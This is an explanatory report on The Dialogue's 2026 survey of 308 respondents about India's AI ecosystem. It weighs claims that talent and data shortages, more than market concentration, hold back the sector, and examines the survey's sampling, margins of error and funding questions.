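# The Dialogue's 2026 survey on what limits India's AI growth: talent, data and market concentration

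## What The Dialogue asked and what it reported

On 19 August 2026 the Indian think tank The Dialogue published *Competition, Innovation, and Market Structure in India's AI Ecosystem: An Empirical Assessment*, a report based on a survey of 308 startups, business users and consumers. The Dialogue concluded that a shortage of skilled staff and a lack of common data standards hold back India's artificial intelligence (AI) sector more than market concentration or exclusionary conduct by large technology firms does.

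The Dialogue is a public policy think tank in New Delhi, according to ITIF's profile of its founding director, *Kazim Rizvi*. Rizvi said in Crayon Data's *In conversation with Kazim Rizvi on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows* (2018) that "a few frustrated Indians" founded it in 2017. It holds an annual conference on competition law, and speakers at the third one wanted competition policy to fit India's wider aims for technology and innovation, according to SMEStreet's *The Dialogue's conference experts call for a balanced competition policy*.

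In 2024 the government published a draft Digital Competition Bill, which would set rules in advance for the largest digital firms. TelecomLive's *Proposed Digital Competition Bill likely to hurt MSMEs and startups* reported that The Dialogue had surveyed opinion on the draft and warned that it could hurt small businesses and startups that rely on digital services. The Dialogue therefore had a public position on a closely related question before the AI survey, and the new conclusion is consistent with it. The figures may still be right, but this is a reason to check them carefully.

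The 2026 survey covered AI developers (startups and others that build AI products), businesses that use AI, and consumers. Developers answered questions about the staff, data, computing power and software they need to compete. Businesses gave their views on AI's results and cost, and consumers gave theirs on the services they use and how easily they can leave them. The survey had no separate group for cloud companies and chip makers, so its findings about those markets mostly reflect customers' opinions.

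### The AI value chain

An AI product depends on a chain of markets, each supplying something the next one needs. This AI value chain consists of data, computing power, models, applications and users. The Competition Commission of India (CCI), the national competition regulator, described a similar chain in an October 2025 market study, which Mondaq's *Re-examining competition in the age of AI* discusses. The CCI's version adds separate layers for fine-tuning and governance, according to Mondaq's *India's AI revolution meets regulation*.

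Bhashini, the Indian government's translation platform, is a useful example because it involves every layer, starting with data. A translation model learns from examples, such as the same sentence in Hindi and Tamil, or a recording of speech with its transcript. Bhashini acts as a common repository for such multilingual datasets, and the IT ministry also offers AI Kosh, an open national repository of datasets and models (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

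Data gathered in one place can still be organised in different ways. For example, a university might label its Tamil recordings by language code and district and split the transcripts into sentences, while a state agency might keep similar recordings under file names alone and split the transcripts into paragraphs. Somebody would have to reconcile the two collections before one model could learn from both. Data standardisation removes that work by putting data from different sources into common formats, definitions and identifiers.

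The developer next needs compute, the processing power that trains and runs the model, mostly on specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). A developer can buy these chips or rent time on them through a public cloud, where a provider sells computing over the internet to many customers. The largest providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. The developer keeps paying after training because every translation request runs the model again. Engineers call each run an inference, and KPMG's *Artificial intelligence for Bharat* (2026) counts more than four billion of them on Bhashini. At that volume, even a tiny change in the price of an inference adds up to a significant sum, so a developer can have plenty of providers to choose from and still struggle with the bill.

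The trained model is the third layer. Bhashini uses a mix of proprietary and open models. The owner of a proprietary model keeps it private and typically sells access. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, even if the original data and code stay secret. People often call these models "open source", though strictly that term means software whose code anyone may use, change and share. A developer who wants a translator for court documents can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on legal text. This costs far less than building a model from scratch.

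The application layer turns a model into a product, such as a phone app, a helpline or a government website. Users come after this layer. Bhashini and the models of Sarvam AI, an Indian company, support more than 20 of the country's official languages, according to IT Brief India. This helps people whose language or literacy would otherwise keep them from using digital services.

Sarvam is a better example than Bhashini, a public platform, of how much a private firm may depend on others. In November 2026, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* discussed Sarvam's plan to offer an inference layer, a service that runs models for customers. The service would support open-weight models, several of them from China, and the government had already given Sarvam preferential access to GPUs. Sarvam thus depends on the state for part of its compute and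 on foreign developers for some of its models, while selling to firms closer to the user.

Competition lawyers describe these positions as upstream and downstream. Parnami, Khatter and colleagues quote the European Commission, which defines the upstream market as the one at the previous stage of the chain and the downstream market as the one at the next. Compute is upstream of models, and models are upstream of applications. Hundreds of startups may compete to sell translation apps while all renting from the same three cloud companies, so anyone who says "the AI market" is or isn't competitive has to specify a stage.

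### Concentration, entry barriers and exclusionary conduct

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of the sales or capacity in a market. A common measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Ten firms with 10% each give 10 × 10² = 1,000. Three firms with 30% each and a fourth with 10% give 3 × 30² + 10² = 2,800, a much more concentrated market. In India, AWS, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, while Nvidia, Intel and AMD lead in AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Safeguarding Competition in India's AI Market* (2025). A survey that asks customers whether they have enough choice measures their perception, which is related to concentration, but calculating the index requires market shares.

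An entry barrier is anything that makes it costly or impossible for a new firm to start competing. *Striking The Right Balance*, written by Rizvi and Agarwal for The Dialogue, divides these barriers into structural, regulatory and behavioural ones. The cost of training a large model would be a structural barrier, a licensing requirement would be a regulatory one, and a contract that forbids customers from using a rival's product would be a behavioural one.

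Barriers don't always fit neatly into one category. Nvidia bundles its GPUs with CUDA, its software platform for programming them, and The India Forum (2026) traces much of the company's dominance to this bundle. As more developers write for CUDA, it becomes more useful to other developers, and customers face more work if they switch to another maker's chips. The barrier began with Nvidia's decision to bundle the two, but its customers' habits and code now help keep it in place.

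Exclusionary conduct is action by a powerful firm that shuts rivals out by means other than a better or cheaper product. For example, a cloud provider that sells its own translation service might charge competing translation startups more than other customers for the same chips. This would be exclusion if the provider's service won because rivals paid the higher price, rather than because it translated better. Mondaq's *Let innovation breathe but keep the doors open* makes a similar distinction between firms that keep their products tied together through superior quality and those that do so through restrictive choices. It recommends that authorities examine both the conduct and its effects.

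The Dialogue's conclusion contains two separate denials, one about concentration and one about exclusionary conduct. Each needs its own evidence, because a market can be highly concentrated without any exclusionary conduct if the leading firms are simply better. Business Standard counts talent shortages and limits on data access, along with high cloud costs, among the entry barriers facing smaller firms. On that view, scarce staff and unusable data are themselves competition problems. Talent and concentration are also hard to separate as explanations if large companies can outbid startups for the few experienced engineers available, since the shortage then helps to keep the market concentrated.

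### The reported figures

The consumer results come from Singh's *The Dialogue Study* (2026). The other figures come from PTI and IANS agency reports published in Rediff's *India's AI Ecosystem* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *85% Of AI Developers Rely On Public Cloud* (2026).

| Finding | Share | Group |
|---|---:|---|
| Talent availability is a significant barrier to competitiveness (joint first with customer adoption) | 47.2% | AI developers |
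| Data standardisation is the biggest data-related hurdle | 63.2% | AI developers |
| Government-held datasets are readily accessible | 15% | AI developers |
| Use public cloud | 85% | AI developers |
| See sufficient choice among compute providers | 74.5% | AI developers |
| Rely on open-source tools | 96.2% | AI developers |
| Rely heavily on open-source tools | 62.2% | AI developers |
| See open-source models as at least a partial substitute for proprietary ones | Over 79% | AI developers |
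| Report a positive impact from AI | About 85% | Businesses using AI |
| Report better decision-making | 61% | Businesses using AI |
| Report faster delivery | 55% | Businesses using AI |
| Find the cost reasonable relative to the benefits | About 67% | Businesses using AI |
| Report a better digital experience | 79% | Consumers |
| Report a better experience from the integration of services | 74% | Consumers |
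| Find it easy to switch between services | 62% | Consumers |

The accounts differ on who gave the first answer. Rediff attributes the 47.2% to "respondents", which could mean everyone in the survey, while Free Press Journal attributes it to AI developers. Free Press Journal's version is more plausible because the barrier tied for first place is customer adoption, meaning the difficulty of getting customers to take up a product. Consumers would be unlikely to list that, since it is a problem for sellers.

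The table's figures for data (63.2%) and talent (47.2%) come from different questions, so they don't show that data is the bigger barrier. The data figure is the share of developers who chose standardisation as the worst of their data problems, and someone could do so while thinking that data problems in general matter little. The talent figure covers barriers to competitiveness as a whole, so it can be compared with the figure for concentration. Talent comes joint first among those barriers, though more than half of the group did not name it as significant.

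Most of the evidence against concentration as a constraint comes from two results. 74.5% of developers see enough choice of compute providers, and over 79% regard open-source models as at least a partial substitute for proprietary ones. A developer who can switch cloud providers or replace a paid model with a free one is less dependent on any single supplier. Singh describes open source as a way to lower entry barriers and reduce startups' dependence on one provider.

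But "at least a partial substitute" combines developers who could drop proprietary models entirely with those who could replace them only for some tasks. The second group may still have to pay whatever the owner of a proprietary model charges for the rest. The table shows even less about exclusionary conduct. Neither Free Press Journal nor Singh gives the share of developers who reported unfair treatment by a large firm, or who named concentration as a barrier, so readers can't directly compare concentration with the 47.2% for talent.

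The business and consumer answers measure whether AI is worth having. Businesses can be pleased or disappointed with a product whether its market is concentrated or competitive. The consumer figure on switching is more useful for judging market power, because easy switching limits a supplier's power over its customers. Even so, 38% did not report that switching was easy, and Singh mentions continuing consumer concerns about how their data is used and about dependence on one company's services. The integration of services that 74% like may also be what creates that dependence.

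### "Developmental and expansionary"

The Dialogue describes the sector as being in a rapid "developmental and expansionary phase", in which weaknesses in the supply of talent and the usability of data are starting to show. Business Standard put India's AI economy at $6 billion in 2024, double its earlier size, and said it could reach $32 billion by 2031. In a market growing that fast, firms may well have trouble hiring before they have trouble with competitors.

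The description suits some layers better than others. The market for applications is young, and today's leaders may not last. The cloud market has had much longer to settle. The India Forum attributes the hyperscalers' dominance in compute and data to their early entry, which won them large market shares. The number of startups can grow even when the leaders of the upstream market they build on are already established.

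To address the talent shortage, The Dialogue wants India to prioritize investment in AI skills, workforce development and talent mobility (the ease with which skilled people can move to where firms need them) as more businesses adopt AI. On the data shortage, it suggests that making existing datasets easier to find, obtain and use could matter as much as publishing more of them. It also asks for continued attention to the affordability of compute, although the survey's answer on the number of providers was reassuring. Neither Free Press Journal nor Singh reports any recommendation to change competition law.

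## How much weight a survey of 308 respondents can bear

Whether India should act on these recommendations depends partly on how good the survey is. The size of a population hardly affects the accuracy of a random sample, so 308 respondents aren't too few just because India has 1.4 billion people. How The Dialogue found the respondents and what it asked them matter much more.

### Who took part

Free Press Journal and Singh don't give the size of each of the three groups or explain how The Dialogue recruited the respondents. To survey a random sample of India's AI developers, a researcher has to pick names by chance from a reasonably complete list and persuade most of those people to answer. Such lists are hard to find, so surveys of startups often recruit through industry bodies, incubators and personal contacts. This is a sensible way to find people who know the subject, but the firms it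 reaches may differ from the ones it misses.

For example, suppose that 30% of Indian AI developers belong to programmes in which cloud companies give startups free computing credits, and that 90% of these members see enough choice of providers, compared with 50% of other developers. The true share of developers who see enough choice is then 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%. A survey that recruited through the programmes' mailing lists might end up with 60% members, and its result would be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. Surveying ten times as many people in the same way would not correct this error.

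The Dialogue has released some details about its respondents before. Its 2024 survey on the draft Digital Competition Bill had over 300 participants, of whom 96% were micro, small or medium enterprises and 89.6% were startups, according to KNN India's *Survey Claims MSMEs' Fear Reduced Ad Spend Under Digital Competition Bill* (2024). A similar breakdown of the AI developers in the 2026 survey, ideally with their size and the layer of the value chain they work in, would let readers compare the sample with what they know about the sector.

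Competition law professors Vikas Kathuria and Shilpi Bhattacharya wrote in ThePrint (*India's think tanks double up as lobbyists, give no disclosures. Hurt policymaking*, 2025) that most recent reports on the likely effects of India's digital competition bill made sweeping claims about the whole Indian market from unrepresentative samples, such as university students or narrow groups of small businesses. They did not name the reports, so it is unclear whether The Dialogue's were among them.

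### About 106 developers

The 47.2% who named talent can't be a share of all 308 people surveyed, unless some skipped the question, because 145 people would be 47.1% and 146 would be 47.4%. This helps to settle whether the figure refers to AI developers or, as Rediff and Singh put it, "respondents".

A group of 106 fits much better:

| Answer | Reported share | Developers out of 106 | Calculated share |
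|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rely on open-source tools | 96.2% | 102 | 96.2% |
| See sufficient choice of compute providers | 74.5% | 79 | 74.5% |
| Data standardisation is the biggest data-related hurdle | 63.2% | 67 | 63.2% |
| Rely heavily on open-source tools | 62.2% | 66 | 62.3% |
| Talent availability is a significant barrier | 47.2% | 50 | 47.2% |
| Government-held datasets are readily accessible | 15% | 16 | 15.1% |

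The one mismatch, on heavy reliance, could be a rounding slip, or it could come from adding two percentages that were already rounded. If 33 developers chose "high" and 33 chose "very high", each share would round to 31.1%, and the two would add up to 62.2%.

Of all the possible numbers of developers up to 308, only 106 and 212 reproduce the other four figures that have a decimal place. The smaller number is more likely because it would leave 202 people for the other two groups, so all three could be about the same size, whereas 212 developers would leave only 96 businesses and consumers combined. This is an inference, and if The Dialogue's report states the number of developers, that number should replace it. If the inference is right, the finding on talent comes from the answers of about 50 people.

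The calculation also assumes that every developer answered all of these questions, but in a long questionnaire some may not have. Elevation Capital's *AI Adoption Survey Report* (2026), a venture capital firm's survey of Indian startups, calculates each percentage from the people who answered that question and leaves out results when too few did. If many developers in The Dialogue's survey have never tried to get a government dataset, a low share who find them "readily accessible" could partly reflect lack of interest, depending on how The Dialogue counted those developers.

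### The margin of error

Even a random sample will differ from the population by chance. If a share p of a sample of n people gives some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If researchers drew many random samples and calculated a range this way each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. For the talent finding, p is 0.472 and n is about 106, so the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.472 × 0.528 / 106) ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points.

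The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 57%, so the survey doesn't show whether talent is a significant barrier for most developers. Anyone who takes "respondents" to mean all 308 would put the margin at only 5.6 points and think the figure is considerably more precise than it is.

Other findings are less sensitive to sampling error. Among respondents, 74.5% see enough choice of compute providers, with a margin of error of 8.3 points, and even the bottom of that range, about 66%, is a clear majority. The share who find government datasets readily accessible would probably stay below 22% after allowing for error.

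The Dialogue's main conclusion compares barriers, though, and a comparison has its own margin of error. Suppose 50 of the 106 developers named talent as a barrier, 42 named market concentration, and 30 of them named both. Talent would lead by eight developers, or 7.5 points, but the margin of error on that lead would be about 10 points, so concentration might be just as common a complaint among Indian developers as a whole. Without the survey's figure for concentration, readers can't tell how large the actual lead was.

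These margins are valid only for a random sample. If The Dialogue recruited developers in some other way, the margins leave out the kind of error in the cloud-credit example. The real uncertainty is then probably larger than 9.5 points, and nobody can calculate how much larger without knowing more about who was missed.

### The firms that never started

A survey of AI developers has survivorship bias because it can't reach people who tried to become AI developers and failed. Suppose 200 people want to start AI companies, and 100 of them never do because they lack access to compute. Of the 100 who do start, 75 are satisfied with their access. A perfect survey of existing firms would report 75% satisfaction, yet only 75 of the original 200, or 37.5%, got access that satisfied them. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the 100 who never started aren't on any list of AI companies.

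The bias would overturn the finding on compute if correcting for it brought the share of people who see sufficient choice among providers from 74.5% to below half. If a fraction f of would-be developers never starts because of a lack of choice, the corrected share is 74.5% × (1 − f), so f would have to exceed about one third. That seems like a lot for startups that build applications, since they can rent computing by the hour and start small. It is more plausible for companies that want to train large models from scratch and need a great many chips before they earn anything.

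Survivor bias affects the talent figure too, because some founders presumably gave up when they couldn't hire anyone. But a startup that is short of engineers can often carry on with a smaller team and report the problem in a survey, while one that lost its market to a dominant firm's unfair conduct may have closed. Surveys of existing firms will therefore tend to undercount exclusion relative to everyday difficulties such as hiring, which happens to favour The Dialogue's conclusion.

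The results for businesses have a similar weakness. All the businesses that rated AI's impact were already using it. A company that tried it, found it useless and stopped might not have qualified for the survey.

### How The Dialogue worded the questions

The press accounts paraphrase the talent question differently. Rediff describes talent availability as a "significant barrier to competitiveness", Free Press Journal calls it a "major barrier", and Singh writes about "skills gaps". A developer could consider a problem significant but not major. Skills gaps are also not quite the same as a lack of available talent. A company that gets no applicants needs different help from one that gets hundreds who can't do the job.

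The data figure can also be higher than the talent figure when talent is the bigger problem. Suppose ten developers rate every problem from 0 to 10 and count anything above 5 as significant. Six of them give data standardisation a 3 and every other data problem a 1. The other four give standardisation a 1 and some other data problem a 3. Five of the ten give talent an 8. In a survey, 60% would then name standardisation as their biggest data hurdle and 50% would call talent a significant barrier, even though none of the ten considers standardisation significant.

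The "sufficient choice" figure is even harder to compare with the others. The remaining 25.5%, about 27 developers, didn't say they had sufficient choice of compute providers, but comparing this with the 47.2% doesn't show that talent is nearly twice as common a problem. Some of the 27 may have been unsure, and some of the 79 who did see sufficient choice may find every provider too expensive.

To rank barriers properly, The Dialogue would have to ask developers to rate them all on one scale, say from "no obstacle" to "severe obstacle", or to pick the worst from a single list. It may have done something like this for talent and customer adoption, since it ranked them jointly first, but the data and compute figures don't belong in that ranking.

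Kathuria and Bhattacharya also complained about leading and hypothetical questions in surveys on the Digital Competition Bill. The Dialogue's 2024 survey asked at least some hypothetical ones. KNN India reported that 71.6% of participants feared that limits on tailored advertising could significantly reduce their reach, and that 47.7% of the small businesses expected inefficiencies if the law banned bundled services. Participants had to predict the effects of a law that didn't exist, and these two answers cover only its possible harms. A small business might also gain if the law led to lower fees or fairer treatment by the platforms it uses.

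The AI survey looks better in this respect. Judging by press accounts, it asked developers about things they already deal with, such as the tools they use, the providers they can choose from and the datasets they try to obtain. People usually describe such things more reliably than they predict the effects of a future law.

### Whether the survey asked about concentration

The most useful check on The Dialogue's conclusion would be to see whether the survey let developers name concentration or exclusionary conduct as a barrier. If "dominance of large technology firms" was on the same list as talent and customer adoption, and few developers chose it, the survey directly supports the conclusion. If the option wasn't on the list, nobody could have chosen it, so its absence from the top of the ranking isn't evidence for the conclusion.

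The press accounts don't make clear which it was. Free Press Journal addresses competition only indirectly, treating the 74.5% who see sufficient choice as a sign that access to compute providers isn't a widespread competition constraint. That inference is reasonable for access to compute, but it doesn't extend to how providers treat their customers or to the markets for models and applications. Singh mentions consumer concerns about dependence, without giving a percentage, which suggests that The Dialogue asked consumers something close to a question about lock-in.

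It would be better to ask developers about specific events than to ask whether they face exclusionary conduct, since few of them will know what the term covers. A survey could ask, for example, whether a supplier that also competes with them has refused to serve them, charged them more than other customers or stopped them from using a rival's product in the past two years. A developer can answer that from memory, and a researcher can follow up on the cases.

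### Funding and independence

Neither Free Press Journal nor Singh says who funded the AI survey. News stories about think-tank studies often leave this out, so the omission is no reason to suspect a hidden sponsor. The report's funding statement or The Dialogue's accounts may name the funder.

Kathuria and Bhattacharya write that India had more than 600 think tanks in 2020, and that think tanks must disclose foreign funding but face no general rule on disclosure. They want a requirement to disclose funding, affiliations, sampling methods and questionnaires for all public research. According to Storyboard18, startups have similarly asked that institutions bidding to carry out the official market study on digital competition disclose their funding and potential conflicts of interest.

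Konark Bhandari's August 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, which examines the practices that the Digital Competition Bill would have restricted, is a good example of disclosure. Bhandari states near the top that Google India and Amazon Seller Services, which both had an interest in the subject, supported the research in part. Readers therefore know to look closely at choices that could have helped the sponsors, though the sponsorship doesn't make his arguments wrong.

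This may matter especially in India. SOMO, a research group that campaigns against corporate power, alleges in *Big Tech Lobbying in India* that large technology companies financed a network of consultancies and think tanks to shape the debate on the bill, which the government withdrew in August 2025. The report relies partly on an unnamed researcher. It doesn't mention The Dialogue, so its allegations aren't evidence about the AI survey.

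The Dialogue's views are better documented than its funding. It used its 2024 survey to urge the government to "reconsider the necessity" of the Digital Competition Bill and described claims of unfairness as "unsubstantiated", according to Outlook Business' *MSMEs Fear Disruptions from Digital Competition Bill Restrictions, Study Urges Reassessment*. It also wanted the CCI to enforce existing law more actively in sectors where small businesses were dissatisfied. In Deccan Chronicle's *Charting India's AI Future*, The Dialogue's founder and a colleague backed the recommendations of the CCI's study of AI markets and warned about concentration. The organisation is sceptical of strict rules set in advance, but it doesn't deny that AI markets can have competition problems.

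### From opinions to causes

Even if the sample was random, the questions were clear and the funder had no stake in the result, the answers would still be opinions about what gets in a developer's way, whereas The Dialogue's conclusion is about what holds back a whole sector. A founder knows from experience how long it took to hire an engineer, or whether a ministry ever replied to a request for data, but is less likely to know whether a large competitor gets cheaper chips from the same cloud provider. The Competition Commission of India also relied on participants' honesty in its study, where it states that it assumed their information was not incorrect or misleading.

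A survey like this also gives each of the 106 developers equal weight, even if one employs 500 people and matters far more for the sector's growth than another that employs three. Fifty small firms could be short of staff while a handful of large ones, with most of the sector's revenue, worry mainly about the price of chips. The share of developers who name a barrier therefore doesn't show how much growth that barrier prevents.

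Even if the ranking of complaints is correct, the government couldn't tell from it which problem to tackle first. Removing the most common barrier may achieve little if another remains. A startup that hires three machine-learning engineers still needs usable data, and it may then find that it can't afford to train the model.

Rediff quotes The Dialogue as saying that talent "is emerging as a critical constraint", which implies that the problem is growing. A single survey can't show a trend. The Dialogue could test the claim by asking a similar sample the same questions in a year or two, or by comparing the answers with several years of data on vacancies and pay.

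## The two most-cited barriers: skilled staff and customer adoption

The Dialogue's conclusion is about scarce staff and unstandardised data, but India's AI developers named customer adoption as a barrier as often as talent, at 47.2% each. Rediff mentions the tie, while Free Press Journal and Singh give the figure only for talent.

If 106 developers answered, about 50 of them named each barrier, but the survey's implications depend on how many named both. If the same 50 named both, roughly half the startups would be short of both staff and customers, and the other 56 would have neither problem. If nobody named both, about 100 of the 106 would have one problem or the other, and training more engineers would do little for the half that already have engineers but lack orders. The Dialogue could show how far the two groups overlap by publishing the number of developers who chose both.

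### Researchers, engineers and ordinary staff

"AI talent" can mean at least three groups of people. Researchers can train a new Tamil speech model from scratch. Engineers can turn an existing model into a telephone helpline that copes with bad lines, costs little per call and passes difficult cases to a human. Ordinary employees, such as a clerk at the bank that buys the helpline, need to know how to use it and when to doubt its answers. Training a researcher takes many years and training the clerk takes perhaps a few days or weeks, so a country can easily have plenty of one group and few of another.

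The survey mostly measured the supply of engineers. According to ProMarket's *India's AI Market Regulation Risks Falling on Dated Ideas*, the CCI found that about two-thirds of Indian AI startups build applications and only 3% develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. If The Dialogue's sample had the same mix, about 70 of the 106 developers build applications and about three train foundation models, which is too few to tell whether India has enough researchers.

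Ordinary staff mostly work for the startups' customers. A startup that loses a sale because the buyer's employees can't use the product would probably blame customer adoption rather than talent. The survey may therefore have recorded one skills shortage under "talent" and part of another, among customers' staff, under "customer adoption".

Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* is a better source on researchers than a survey of startups. In it, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang analysed more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, and compared the results with a similar count for 2022. India's share of this elite group fell by 2 percentage points, and no Indian institution made the ranking of top institutions in either year.

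The fall in India's share doesn't necessarily mean that it has fewer elite researchers. The share of authors with a first degree from China rose by 11 points over the same period, to 57%, so the combined share of all other countries fell by 11 points. The conference also grew, so the number of authors from India could have risen even as their share fell. These changes don't explain as easily why no Indian institutions appear in the ranking.

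Other evidence suggests that research is India's weak point. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) reports that India ranks second to the United States in overall talent scores in two of three categories, but that its AI talent is growing more because of market demand than because of advances in science and research. That demand is mostly for people who can apply models. According to the Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, training advanced models requires so much capital, computing power, data and energy that it favours a few firms. A country with few such firms has few jobs for people who can train large models, and some of them will look for work elsewhere.

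In Deloitte's 2026 survey of businesses that use AI, Indian companies similarly reported less specialist AI expertise than the global average, according to The Week's *Indian firms lead global peers in AI adoption but lag in expertise* (2026). Business Today's *India is racing ahead in AI adoption but falling behind* (2026) places India near the bottom of the 15 surveyed markets for deep technical expertise in next-generation AI. However, executives were rating their own companies, and executives at companies that use AI heavily may be more aware of what their staff can't do.

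### Shortage or low pay?

Economists say there is a shortage when employers want to hire more people at the going wage than are willing to work for it. Suppose experienced AI engineers earn 30 lakh (3 million) rupees a year and a startup offers 20 lakh. The founder will get few good applicants and may report in a survey that talent is scarce, even though another company paying 30 lakh fills the same job within weeks. The founder's problem is a lack of money, and more engineers in the city would solve it only if they brought the going wage down.

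Three kinds of evidence help to tell the two situations apart:

- **Pay growth.** In a shortage, employers bid against each other, so pay in the scarce occupation should rise faster than pay in comparable ones.
- **Time to fill vacancies.** Jobs should stay open for longer, even at companies that offer the going wage.
- **Emigration.** People who leave reduce the local supply, and their reasons for going show whether local employers are losing them over pay or over something else.

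The newest Indian data are mostly counts of hires and job advertisements. According to Business Standard, AI's share of hiring through LinkedIn has risen in each of the past six years except 2022. SocialTalent's *India's AI Talent Shortage* cites the June 2026 JobSpeak index from the job site Naukri, which showed AI hiring in the IT sector up 16% from a year earlier and total IT listings down 3%. If AI jobs had been 10 of every 100 IT listings a year earlier, they would now be 11.6 of every 97, or about 12%, and other IT listings would have fallen about 5%, from 90 to 85.4.

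Demand is moving towards AI skills, but a shortage also requires supply to fall behind. If colleges and retraining produced new AI engineers as fast as companies wanted them, hiring would grow in the same way while pay and waiting times stayed flat. The LinkedIn figure is mild evidence against a severe shortage, since it counts jobs that employers managed to fill. SocialTalent writes that the supply of job-ready professionals isn't keeping pace with demand, but it sells training to recruiters and benefits if employers believe hiring has become difficult.

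Hiring figures also depend on what counts as an AI job. A Nasscom–Indeed study ranked India second only to Singapore in the share of job postings that mention AI, according to CIO&Leader's *AI hiring is surging across India, but a skills crisis is emerging*. Such a posting could be for a machine-learning engineer or for a marketing assistant who writes emails with a chatbot, and the marketing job raises that share without making engineers scarcer.

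Neither of those tests gives a clear answer for India, because hiring counts can't replace figures on pay and waiting times. The Dialogue could have run a rough version of both by asking developers how long their last engineering vacancy stayed open and what salary they offered. Fifty developers who had offered the market rate and waited six months would be much stronger evidence of a shortage than fifty who called talent a significant barrier.

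According to the World Economic Forum's *The future of jobs in India* (2025), many of India's top technology graduates emigrate to the United States and Europe, where salaries are higher and careers and working conditions look more attractive. This suggests that pay is part of the reason India's employers are losing people.

Emigration may be easing among elite researchers. Ma and Yang write that the share of Indian talent working in the United States fell between 2022 and 2025. This could mean that a smaller share of India's elite researchers now work there, or that Indians make up a smaller share of the elite researchers in the United States, which might be only because more Chinese researchers arrived. Either way, the finding is weak evidence about the application engineers most startups want, since few of them publish at NeurIPS.

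Complaints about AI staffing are also common outside India. The *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026), a global study for the Linux Foundation, found that 47% of organisations were understaffed in AI. The closeness to The Dialogue's 47.2% is a coincidence, because the question and the respondents were different. But if about half of organisations worldwide say they lack AI staff, a similar figure for Indian developers doesn't show that India is at a particular disadvantage. The Dialogue would need a comparison with developers elsewhere to show that.

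### What Nasscom means by "AI-native"

In July 2026 Nasscom, India's technology industry association, published a study of young technology workers that seems at first to contradict The Dialogue's survey. Nearly 70% of the workers were "AI-proficient" and about 23% were "AI-native", according to *India Set to Lead Global AI-Native Talent Hub* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. In *The State of AI-Native Talent in India* (2026), Nasscom describes the study as the country's first benchmark of such talent.

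The study uses an index of people's capabilities to sort them into tiers, the highest of which is AI-native. According to SAPinsider, it covers workers with up to three years' experience, and the clearest gaps are in engineering judgment, technical depth and "AI orchestration", roughly the ability to make several AI tools or agents work together on a task. In *The AI-Native Myth*, Flanagan (2026) writes that AI-native engineers have the technical depth and independence to build and deploy AI systems, and that more than 90% of early-career technology professionals already use AI tools.

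Suppose Nasscom assessed 1,000 young workers. More than 900 would use AI tools and nearly 700 would be proficient, but only about 230 could be trusted to build and deploy something with AI. A startup that needs an engineer to run its translation service would choose from the 230, while an employer who wants staff to write routine code faster could consider most of the 700. The startup could therefore complain of a shortage when the other employer doesn't, and both could be describing the same workforce accurately.

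The percentages depend on where Nasscom drew the lines between its tiers. A slightly stricter test might have put 15% of the same people in the top tier, and a looser one 35%. The 23% is useful for comparing colleges or tracking progress from year to year, if Nasscom keeps the test the same. It can't show whether India has enough AI-native engineers, because that also depends on how many jobs need one, and 23% of a very large workforce could still be more people than India's startups could ever hire.

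The study also leaves out the people startups may find hardest to hire. A company with eight employees can't easily supervise beginners, so it tends to look for someone who has already kept an AI product running for a few years. People with three years' experience or less are unlikely to have done much of this.

The supply of experienced engineers may shrink. Sangeeta Gupta, Nasscom's chief strategy officer, warned that India could end up with a workforce that is "AI-reliant rather than AI-native", and she asked employers to redesign training for new staff as routine work declines. Junior engineers have traditionally learned by fixing small bugs and writing simple code, which AI tools now do well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024, though that figure isn't specific to India. If companies hire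 fewer beginners today, there will be fewer people with five years' experience in 2031.

### The 53% gap

The Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi (2026) cites a study as finding a 53% shortage of generative-AI talent, a 55–60% shortage of cloud experts, and AI skills among only 16% of Indian IT staff. The two shortage figures appear to repeat a forecast for 2026 that TeamLease Digital, a staffing company, made in 2025. If so, the 53% is a projection rather than a count of unfilled jobs, and it comes from a company that earns money by filling them.

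The 53% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that there are only 47 qualified people for every 100 generative-AI jobs, which would leave 53% of the jobs empty. Or it could mean that demand exceeds supply by 53%, with 153 jobs for every 100 qualified people, which would leave about 35% of the jobs empty. In both cases, the gap depends on who counts as qualified, and it would look much smaller using Nasscom's proficient tier than using its AI-native tier.

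The size of such a gap also depends on the wage. At 60 lakh rupees a year, more engineers would learn the skill or come home from abroad, and fewer companies would want to hire them. The Daily Thanthi figures add little to The Dialogue's finding unless someone finds the original calculation and checks how it defines a job and a qualified person, and what salary it uses.

### A large workforce that startups can't hire

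India's AI workforce has more than tripled since 2016 and makes up about 16% of the world's AI talent, according to KPMG. Half of the country's developers still call hiring a significant barrier, and part of the reason may be that skilled workers already have other jobs.

Many of them work for global capability centres, offices in India where foreign companies do their own engineering, finance and other professional work. Basu (2026) reports in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* that these centres employed 1.9 million professionals in 2024 and 2.36 million in 2025, an increase of 460,000, or 24%. Basu notes that the total covers all professional staff, not just those in AI jobs. But even if only one in a hundred of the additional employees was an AI engineer, the centres would have added 4,600 AI engineers.

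An engineer who joins a foreign bank's centre in Bengaluru still counts as Indian talent, but a local startup has lost her as a potential hire. The bank can probably pay her more, because it compares her salary with the cost of an engineer in London or New York. National workforce figures therefore overstate the number of people a startup could hire. Emigration figures also understate the competition from foreign employers, because they leave out engineers who work for those employers in India.

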